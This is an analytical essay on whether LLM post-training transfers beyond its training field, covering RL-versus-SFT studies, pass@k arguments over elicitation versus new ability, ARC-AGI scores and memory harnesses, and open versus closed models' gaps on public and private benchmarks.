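Researchers have studied transfer from mathematics more thoroughly, partly because so many developers use mathematics problems for RL. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that many did better at mathematics without improving elsewhere. Models trained by RL generally transferred more than models trained by SFT. To compare the methods directly, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, once with RL and once with SFT. The SFT version was trained to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions.

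| Average score | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The 51.0 is the average of the four published scores, which the paper misprints as 60.0. To summarise transfer, the researchers use an index based on relative gains:

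index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the starting score. For RL, the published index for other reasoning is 79.6, and this apparently very strong transfer comes mostly from ACPBench, a planning test. The score on ACPBench rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent, a relative gain of 511 per cent, while the relative gains on the other three tests ranged from 7 to 37 per cent.

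That starting score was probably much too low. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same untrained model on ACPBench and reported a score of 54.3 per cent. After RL on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems, the model scored 66.1, almost the same as in the earlier study. Using 54.3 as the starting score reduces the index to about 14. The two groups presumably prompted or graded the untrained model differently. Most of the apparent transfer to planning would then be a change in how the model gave its answers, as in the multiple-choice results that Lyu re-scored.

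Answer format can exaggerate losses too. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a statement contains made-up information, so guessing yes or no should be right about half the time. Huan and colleagues' SFT model scored 2.3 per cent, which is too far below chance for forgetting to explain, so the grading program must have failed to recognise most of the answers.

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same problems. These are the changes in score on every test outside mathematics:

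| Test | Qwen (points) | Gemma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| DELTA (programming) | −0.2 | +4.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| ToolUse (choosing and calling tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | +4.2 | −4.2 |
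| CoQA (questions in conversation) | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up information) | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | −8.4 | −1.7 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | −7.7 | −1.2 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests, though on two of those eight at least one model changed by less than a point. Qwen gained an average of 3.4 points, but only 0.5 without CoQA. CoQA compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, so a model can gain a lot by answering more briefly. Without CoQA, Gemma lost about one point on average.

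Gemma may have transferred less because it had learned less. Its average on four mathematics tests rose by only 2 points, compared with 12 for Qwen. Gemma had also been through instruction training, whereas Qwen was a raw base model that could gain simply by learning to answer questions properly. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered, but its results are still a good reason not to generalise from one base model, which is what Huan and colleagues' controlled study did.

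To explain such mixed results, Cheng and colleagues propose that RL mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. In their mathematical model, the system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, long training leaves only the strategies that the training problems support most, in their original proportions:

new probability = old probability / total old probability of the surviving strategies

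Suppose a model facing a new problem tries algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 10% and estimation 40%. If mathematics training eliminates estimation and keeps the ratio of algebra to search the same, the model will try algebra 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% of the time and search 0.1 / 0.6 = 17%. It will do better on tasks that need search but fail those that need estimation. The same training can help one model and hurt another if they initially used these methods at different rates.

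Qwen's written solutions fit this account fairly well. In 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the base model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question, compared with 2.66 after RL. About an eighth of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that the base model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question, although it might have done so with more attempts.

Transfer can fail even between versions of the same problem. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used problems about how long a job takes when some steps can run in parallel. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as Python code. Small models trained on graphs or code became good at those versions but did not reliably get better at the ordinary-language ones.

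However, the graph training helped the model learn from later training on ordinary language. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 78.2 per cent on the ordinary-language problems after 40 training steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language, compared with 69.8 per cent after 80 steps on ordinary language alone. Training in one form can evidently make a model learn faster in another, and a test given immediately after the first stage of training would not show this benefit.

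### Elicitation and new ability

A gain in another field may come entirely from elicitation, meaning that training drew out abilities the model already had. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that office training made their model apply knowledge from pretraining more reliably, since it can't have learned about particular software projects from spreadsheets. Whether this counts as a general gain depends on how many tasks the model improves on, not on whether the ability is new. A model that starts checking its work may do better in every field, even if it was always able to check, while a newly learned trick may help on only one benchmark.

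The distinction matters more for forecasting and safety. If post-training only elicits abilities the model gained in pretraining, gains should slow as the model comes closer to using all of them. A safety evaluator would also have to assume that the earlier model already had any dangerous ability that post-training brought out.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c are correct, the estimate for k attempts is

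pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one attempt, this is ordinary accuracy. With hundreds, it shows which problems the model can solve at all.

Average accuracy on a single attempt and the share of problems solved within many attempts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent, and RL changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average accuracy rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve the easier one and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the harder one, while the trained model will almost certainly solve only the easier one. The expected share of problems solved therefore falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

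Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by RL did better with one or a few attempts, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised one-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the score with 256 attempts. The researchers concluded that current RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but reduces the number of problems they can solve overall.

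They got a different result for distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one. A Qwen model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. This is another reason to score the two stages of the office-work experiment separately, since imitating Kimi K2.6 could have added abilities that RL alone would not.

### Replies to the many-attempts test

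One objection is that a model with enough attempts will hit the right answer by luck. Cheng and colleagues' base Qwen model reached 100 per cent on GPQA-Diamond with 1,024 attempts, but GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would do the same. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

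This reply is only partly convincing. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning. They checked its reliability by hand, but its judgements may still be biased towards the tidier style of RL-trained models. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions to 25 GSM8K questions that the base model rarely got right, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. More importantly, they saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing probably explains some of the base models' success in mathematics, but not in programming.

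Another reply is that the usual benchmarks leave RL little to add. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Pretraining included problems of 2 to 10 operations. RL improved one-attempt accuracy on these problems but not the score with 128 attempts. After RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, scores with 128 attempts on harder problems rose by as much as 42 points. Answers counted only if the steps were also correct, which excluded lucky guesses.

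They also tested whether RL can transfer a skill to a new setting, such as from problems about zoo animals to problems about schools. RL failed when the new setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, but worked well at 1 per cent, even when those examples were of the simplest kind. If large models behave similarly, apparent far transfer may depend on pretraining that already included a little of the other field. Large models' pretraining data include at least a little of nearly everything, so this condition is probably easy to meet. However, the experimental models had only 100 million parameters and did only arithmetic.

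Agents may also differ from models that answer in one reply, because repeated attempts can't make up for an inability to base one search on the result of another. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool, and gave it 64 attempts at each test question. On 100 questions that required two linked searches, the trained model solved five that the base model never solved and failed one that the base model had solved. They describe this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. On 100 mathematics problems, the model trained on search questions gained three and lost three, so there was no sign of far transfer.

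Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem and found both patterns. Mathematics training raised Qwen's one-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.7 to 33.5 per cent, but its accuracy with 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0 to 83.3 per cent, a difference of two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that was not in the training, accuracy rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. RL therefore doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, even outside its training field.

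But a higher score with 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that an ability is new. If training raises a strategy's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, the model can solve a problem that looked impossible without having learned a new strategy. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce every solution. "New" can therefore only mean new within a realistic number of attempts. A strategy that the old model would try once in a million attempts is of practically no use to someone who needs an answer today.

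### What a convincing experiment needs

A study of far transfer has to start with a fair score for the model before training. The ACPBench results show how much the measured gain depends on this score. At this stage, the model needs clear instructions, worked examples and a grader that recognises answers in any reasonable form. Testing it with both one attempt and many attempts per problem would help to show whether training made it more reliable or enabled it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

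This kind of experiment also needs a control, which is a copy of the model trained for as long on other data. Active control groups in cognitive training studies and Shao and colleagues' random rewards serve the same purpose. For the office-work experiment, a good control would imitate the same number of Kimi K2.6's runs and get the same amount of RL, but on short tasks with the same tools. If it also gained nearly 6 points on SWE-bench Pro, practice at long tasks would not be the reason. Another copy trained on software tasks would show how close the gain from office work comes to the gain from direct practice. Ritchie and colleagues say they made no such comparison.

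Researchers should choose the tests before they see any results. In the Qwen experiment, someone could claim that mathematics training produced gains of 12 to 42 points by reporting only ACPBench, CoQA and MC-TACO, or losses of about 8 points on each test by reporting only ToolUse and the two safety tests. Either selection would be accurate but misleading. For the same reason, researchers should report losses as well as gains, including individual tasks that the model used to solve and now fails.

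| Study | Model before training | Control trained on other data | Tests chosen in advance | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and colleagues | Yes | No | Not stated, but not used for tuning | No overall losses; newly failed tasks not analysed |
| Robinson | Yes | No | Not stated | Slight fall in finance |
| Huan and colleagues | Yes, but one doubtful score | No | Not stated | Reported |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | No | Eight of 14 came from Huan and colleagues | Reported |

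None of the four studies has a control trained on unrelated data, though Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on mathematics and programming together. Repeated training runs would also help, since Ritchie and colleagues' result comes from a single run.

A study is even more persuasive if its explanation predicts where the model should not improve. If office training teaches a model to manage long tasks, it should help with long tasks in law or science but do little for short factual questions in the same subjects. A similar gain on both would suggest a simpler cause, such as better-formatted answers. AC-Small's flat scores on academic questions fit this prediction, but Mercor did not announce the prediction beforehand, and the model also improved on APEX, which involves no tools.

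## The ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar tasks

A model can do well in a new field because its training happened to include something similar. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has tried since 2019 to build tests that rule this out by making every task unfamiliar. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. By this definition, a program that masters Go after millions of games is highly skilled but not necessarily intelligent, because enough practice can make up for slow learning.

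Chollet's original test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, has since published two more versions. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

### Grid puzzles and games without instructions

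ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of input and output grids, typically three. The test-taker works out the rule and has two attempts to draw the output for a new input.

In an invented puzzle of this kind, each input contains several green shapes on a black background. In the output, every shape that encloses a hole turns red and the rest stay green. The new input has different shapes in different places, and a person who has noticed the holes can colour the new shapes in seconds. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as what an object is.

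ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead. Each turn, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, then presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes a move. The instructions for models, given in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to reply. Players have to discover what the shapes are, what the keys do and what counts as winning.

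One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The player has to find a way through, learn the rules of combat and predict where the patrols will go. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score for a level compares the player's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time:

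level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

The ratio is capped at 1.15. A player that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so a player that completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent.

Most people would score below 100 per cent. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

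### What the private tasks hold back

The GSM1k arithmetic problems had new stories and numbers, but a model could solve them with methods it had practised. ARC-AGI tests models on unfamiliar tasks, not just new questions.

| Test | What new tasks share with public ones | What the test-taker must work out |
|---|---|---|
| GSM1k | Question format and methods of solution | The answer to a new problem |
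| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Grids, ten colours, pairs of examples | The rule behind each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Grid, 16 colours, a few kinds of action | The objects, controls, rules and goal of each game |

To check that two games were different enough, the developers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

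Each version has three sets of tasks. Anyone can download the public set and train on it. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test companies' models, which means sending the tasks to outside servers. The companies agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts in its testing policy that some tasks may leak over time. ARC Prize reserves the private set for an annual contest, in which entries run without internet access.

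ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, along with 55 semi-private and 55 private ones. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and it does not accept scores on the public set as official results.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones. Without an agreed comparison of difficulty, we can't tell from the gap in scores whether Sol had been trained on the public games.

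### Scores on the three versions

In December 2024, Chollet announced that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5 per cent when using far more computing power. OpenAI had trained the model on most of the public training puzzles. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that o3 scored 3 per cent on the new version of the test.

The format had not changed, so the drop can't be due to unfamiliar grids. But the new puzzles were much harder, taking people about 300 seconds on average compared with 30 for the old ones. The version of o3 that OpenAI released was also different from the one tested in December. The two scores therefore don't show how much of the earlier result came from practice on the public puzzles.

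Models then improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2, and later on ARC-AGI-3. The table gives scores in per cent, mainly from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 gives every model the same minimal software, while the adapted setup uses the developer's own features for managing memory.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3 | – | – |
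| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

In the latest results, from 4 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the standard setup with 81.2 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Scores took about sixteen months to pass 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but less than six on ARC-AGI-3.

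Models score low when a new version launches partly because the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models. A model can get better at learning in general and still score close to zero on a test built around its remaining weaknesses.

### Evidence that models had absorbed the format

In the foundation's tests, models receive the grid puzzles as rows of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of which colour each number represents. But when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one puzzle, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as strong evidence that the model's training included a good deal of ARC-AGI data.

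The example is persuasive on that point, but it is only one line of reasoning from one model. The colour code is public, so the model could have learned it in ordinary pretraining without its developer preparing it for the test. Knowing the code doesn't show whether the model had seen any private puzzles or how many points it gained from familiarity.

The foundation suspects that models had practised the puzzles as well as read about them. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough for most of the private test puzzles to resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes this has happened with both grid versions, intentionally or not. If so, the models were trained on the test task, which keeping the test puzzles secret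 does not prevent.

Contest entries show how much specialised preparation can raise scores. The winning team in 2025 scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by generating practice puzzles and training its small model further during the test. The following year, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7 per cent. That is close to the 37.6 per cent that ARC Prize (2025) reported for Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model. Nobody would expect such a small network to be useful for much else, so a score in that range is weak evidence of general ability.

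Models that score high on the grid puzzles also often score low on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Mercury 3 Preview, from Inception, scored 61.8 and 0.2 per cent. If these models had solved the puzzles through a general ability to work out new rules, we might expect them to do better at the games. But a game can last hundreds of moves, and a model that understands the rules will still fail if it forgets them.

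### How memory changed the scores

ARC-AGI-3's standard setup is deliberately plain, partly because of an experiment before the launch. The foundation had researchers build harnesses for three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at zero on the game BP35. The foundation concluded that success with a specially built harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games. However, TR87 was not one of the three target games either, so the harness seems to have helped with at least one game it was not built for.

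In July 2026 OpenAI found a different problem with the plain setup. It deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once this record passed 175,000 characters, the setup deleted the oldest part too.

OpenAI turned on two features it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

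ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, uses memory features like those OpenAI had turned on. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games show how much the choice matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
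| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model and the games are the same in both columns, so extra training can't explain the difference. With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort. It could evidently work out nearly all the games, but often failed when it had to rely on its own notes. In this case the better setup elicited an ability the model already had.

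Comparing scores from different setups can greatly exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the use of Astra's 99.9 per cent to support a claim that AGI had arrived. That score, achieved with memory features, is 92 points higher than Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard setup. When both models used the standard setup, the gap was 55 points. When both used memory features, it was about 62 points, though Sol's 38.3 per cent was on the public games and Astra's 99.9 per cent was on the semi-private ones. Astra was much better at these games on either setup than Sol, which was released two months earlier.

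Astra might have become so good because it had been trained on thousands of similar games, or because it had become better at learning in general. Either could produce the same two scores, so the gap between the setups doesn't show why it improved. OpenAI also turned on both features together in its experiment, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Neither setup gives a simple ranking of models. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 leads ARC Prize's main list with 100 per cent to Fable's 97.7, presumably both with adapters. The standard scores partly measure how well a model writes notes for itself. The adapted scores measure a model together with its developer's memory features, which is more relevant to a customer who will use both. All these scores come from single runs on 55 games, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

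Other harnesses supply a strategy as well as memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8, with help from Claude Fable 5 on games where it scored below 80, reached 99 per cent on the public games. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5 per cent on the official leaderboard, according to Karten (2026), in *Continual Harness*. The researchers kept the better of two scores on the games they reran, and the public games had been available for months. But the result suggests that models from the first half of 2026 could already solve many of these games if given a strategy.

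### Preparation or better learning

Developers had the opportunity and a reason to prepare for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation released three sample games in July 2025, eight months before the full launch, and by the end of that year four leading AI companies were reporting ARC-AGI scores for their models. A company could generate practice games much as it could generate puzzles. The private games share a format with the public ones, so habits a model learned from practice, such as trying every key at the start, could help it there too.

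Those habits would not be enough to win, because each game has its own rules. GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In one game, s5i5, the player operates controls that lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra noted each control's position and effect, and listed the changes it planned to make. If Astra had practised on similar games, it had at least learned how to work out the rules of a new one, which is close to what Chollet set out to measure.

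Leaked games are unlikely to explain most of the progress. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.6 per cent on the private games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.6 per cent on the leaderboard shown during the contest. That entry used an open model without internet access and did not train on the test games. As it played, the agent tried short sequences of moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out.

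But Frieder's agent was built for this contest, with some software and training specific to it. Its score shows that a system can learn new games within a known format, but it is weak evidence that the underlying model had improved at unrelated tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that the whole series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

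Chollet's definition also takes account of all the experience a system has had, while ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score counts only its actions in the game. Like Sutskever's two programming students, two models can therefore get the same score when one has practised far more, although by Chollet's definition the one that practised less is more intelligent. The score also leaves out the cost of computing. Astra's run with the adapter at maximum effort cost about $315 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

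Evidence from outside the series makes it more plausible that models have become better at learning. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training cutoff. The game is a sequel, however, so the model may have known a lot about the original. Faisal reports that the foundation also sees a connection with AI's mathematical results in 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they too required setting goals, planning, memory and exploration. Mathematics is very different from grid games, but developers train models heavily on it, so the two gains may have different causes.

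Preparation and better learning have probably both contributed, in different proportions for the two formats. Preparation explains the grid puzzle results more convincingly, since tiny specialised networks do surprisingly well on them and high scores often don't carry over to the games. The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence of learning during the test, but only in games with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize says Astra's score does not amount to AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, called the model impressive but thought the key question was how robust its ability to model a new game would prove.

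Testing existing models on a new format before developers have had time to prepare could help separate the two explanations. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will be one opportunity, but it is meant to require inventing new ideas, so a low score might only mean that the tasks are harder. A better comparison would use tasks that people find about as easy as the ARC-AGI-3 games but that look nothing like them, such as learning the rules of an invented card game through conversation. If GPT-6.2 Astra kept most of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on such tasks when both had the same memory features, practice on grid games would probably not explain the lead.

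## Public and private benchmarks compared

Like ARC Prize, several test makers keep their questions private so that developers can't train on them. If preparing for public benchmarks has raised scores on them, the models whose developers prepared most should do relatively worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026) reports such a difference between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which are available only through a developer's service.

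Eight of the 17 benchmarks in the analysis are private: FrontierMath and its harder Tier 4, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, SimpleBench, WeirdML, FictionLiveBench and METR's time horizons. Together they cover advanced mathematics, puzzles, unusual machine-learning tasks, long works of fiction and long software tasks. The nine public benchmarks include GSM8K, MMLU, GPQA and other tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming.

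### Counting the months between models

The analysis sets score thresholds for each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, it counts the months between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed model released on 12 September 2024, crossed new thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1, an open model released on 20 January 2025, crossed some of the same thresholds, which gives a gap of 4.3 months. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the gap counts only once.

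Ihle dates each gap by the release of the open model, so the result shows how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open models. It doesn't predict when open models will match today's best closed ones, because nobody knows how long the gaps that haven't ended will last.

The method produced about 110 gaps. Smoothed curves through them put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones in May 2026. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

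### Preparation and other explanations

A public test is much easier to prepare for than a private one. Ihle suggests that developers of open models have filtered benchmark questions out of their training data less thoroughly, trained towards the tests, or both.

Developers of closed models can prepare for public tests too, and the comparison detects only the difference between the two groups. Suppose closed models improve by 3 points a month on both kinds of test, and the best open model is 27 points behind on the private one, or nine months. If preparation adds 12 points to the open model's public score and nothing to the closed models', the public gap is

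(27 − 12) / 3 = 5 months

If preparation adds 12 points to every public score, the gap stays at nine months, so the comparison can't reveal that the scores are inflated.

Open developers may prepare more for public benchmarks than closed ones do. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs because they want to look close behind the best closed models. He also describes a market in which the richest American labs pay very high prices for new training tasks, and the labs following them buy the same tasks later at a steep discount. The followers can therefore keep up on a popular test if someone can build tasks that mirror it. Lambert still considers the Chinese models strong and thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting. The GSM1k study found a similar pattern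 on a smaller scale, since the model families whose scores fell most on its new arithmetic problems, Phi and Mistral, were largely open-weight.

But the private benchmarks also test different things. Many of the public ones consist of exam-like questions with short answers, while the private ones are more often puzzles and long or unusual tasks, at which open models may be worse. When the benchmarks are grouped by subject, the "reasoning" group has the largest gap, but all three of its benchmarks are private, so either the subject or the secrecy could be responsible. Nobody has written matched private questions for these public benchmarks, the way GSM1k was written to match GSM8K.

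Some of the private tests are also less private for closed models. OpenAI has had access to most of FrontierMath, and ARC Prize has to send its semi-private tasks to the companies whose models it tests. If this exposure raised closed models' scores, they passed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, which makes the gap on private tests look longer than it is.

Open models may score lower on private benchmarks because of where they are hosted. To keep their questions private, evaluators often avoid the developer's own service and run open models through other companies that promise not to keep the data. These companies sometimes serve a subtly degraded version of the model. Epoch AI checked for this when it ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on Fireworks, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the model did equally well on public benchmarks there and on DeepSeek's own service. But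 so many requests failed that Epoch scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3 instead of all 290, which made the result less precise.

The public scores have a different weakness, because most of the GSM8K and MMLU results come from developers, who can choose favourable settings. If developers of open models did this more than developers of closed ones, the gap on public benchmarks would look too short even if nobody had trained specially for them. The self-reported scores are mostly from 2023 and 2024, so they affect the trend more than they affect the current figures. Six benchmarks each had a single evaluator: GPQA, the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME on the public side, and WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tasks on the private side. Comparing only these six would be cleaner, but the analysis doesn't do this.

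The first model to pass a threshold is also often one that scored above its true level by luck. Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early. The effect could be large on small tests. On FrontierMath Tier 4, with its 48 private problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19 per cent has a standard error of 6 points, which is more than the distance between two thresholds.

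Open models that nobody has tested cause a similar error. Claude Opus 4.7 chose which thresholds to leave out because an untested model would probably have passed them first, and Ihle reviewed its choices and restored some of the data. In the discussion of the analysis, a reader pointed to a US government evaluation in which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Ihle had not used this score because the test conditions differed from ARC Prize's. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 63 per cent in the government's test and about 69 per cent in ARC Prize's. A similar official score for DeepSeek would have added some gaps of only about five months to the private data.

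Most of these errors would lengthen the private gap or shorten the public one. Heavier preparation by open developers could plausibly explain part of the four-month difference, but probably not all of it.

### Other estimates of the gap

In May 2026, Epoch AI made its own estimate of how far open models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

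The answer depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). These scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch's rule can treat an open model as matching a closed one that scored slightly higher. If the open model must have the higher score, the average gap is six months. Ihle's thresholds also ignore the uncertainty in scores, so six months is the better figure to compare with the 4 to 6 and 8 to 10 months.

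Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public benchmarks. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models.

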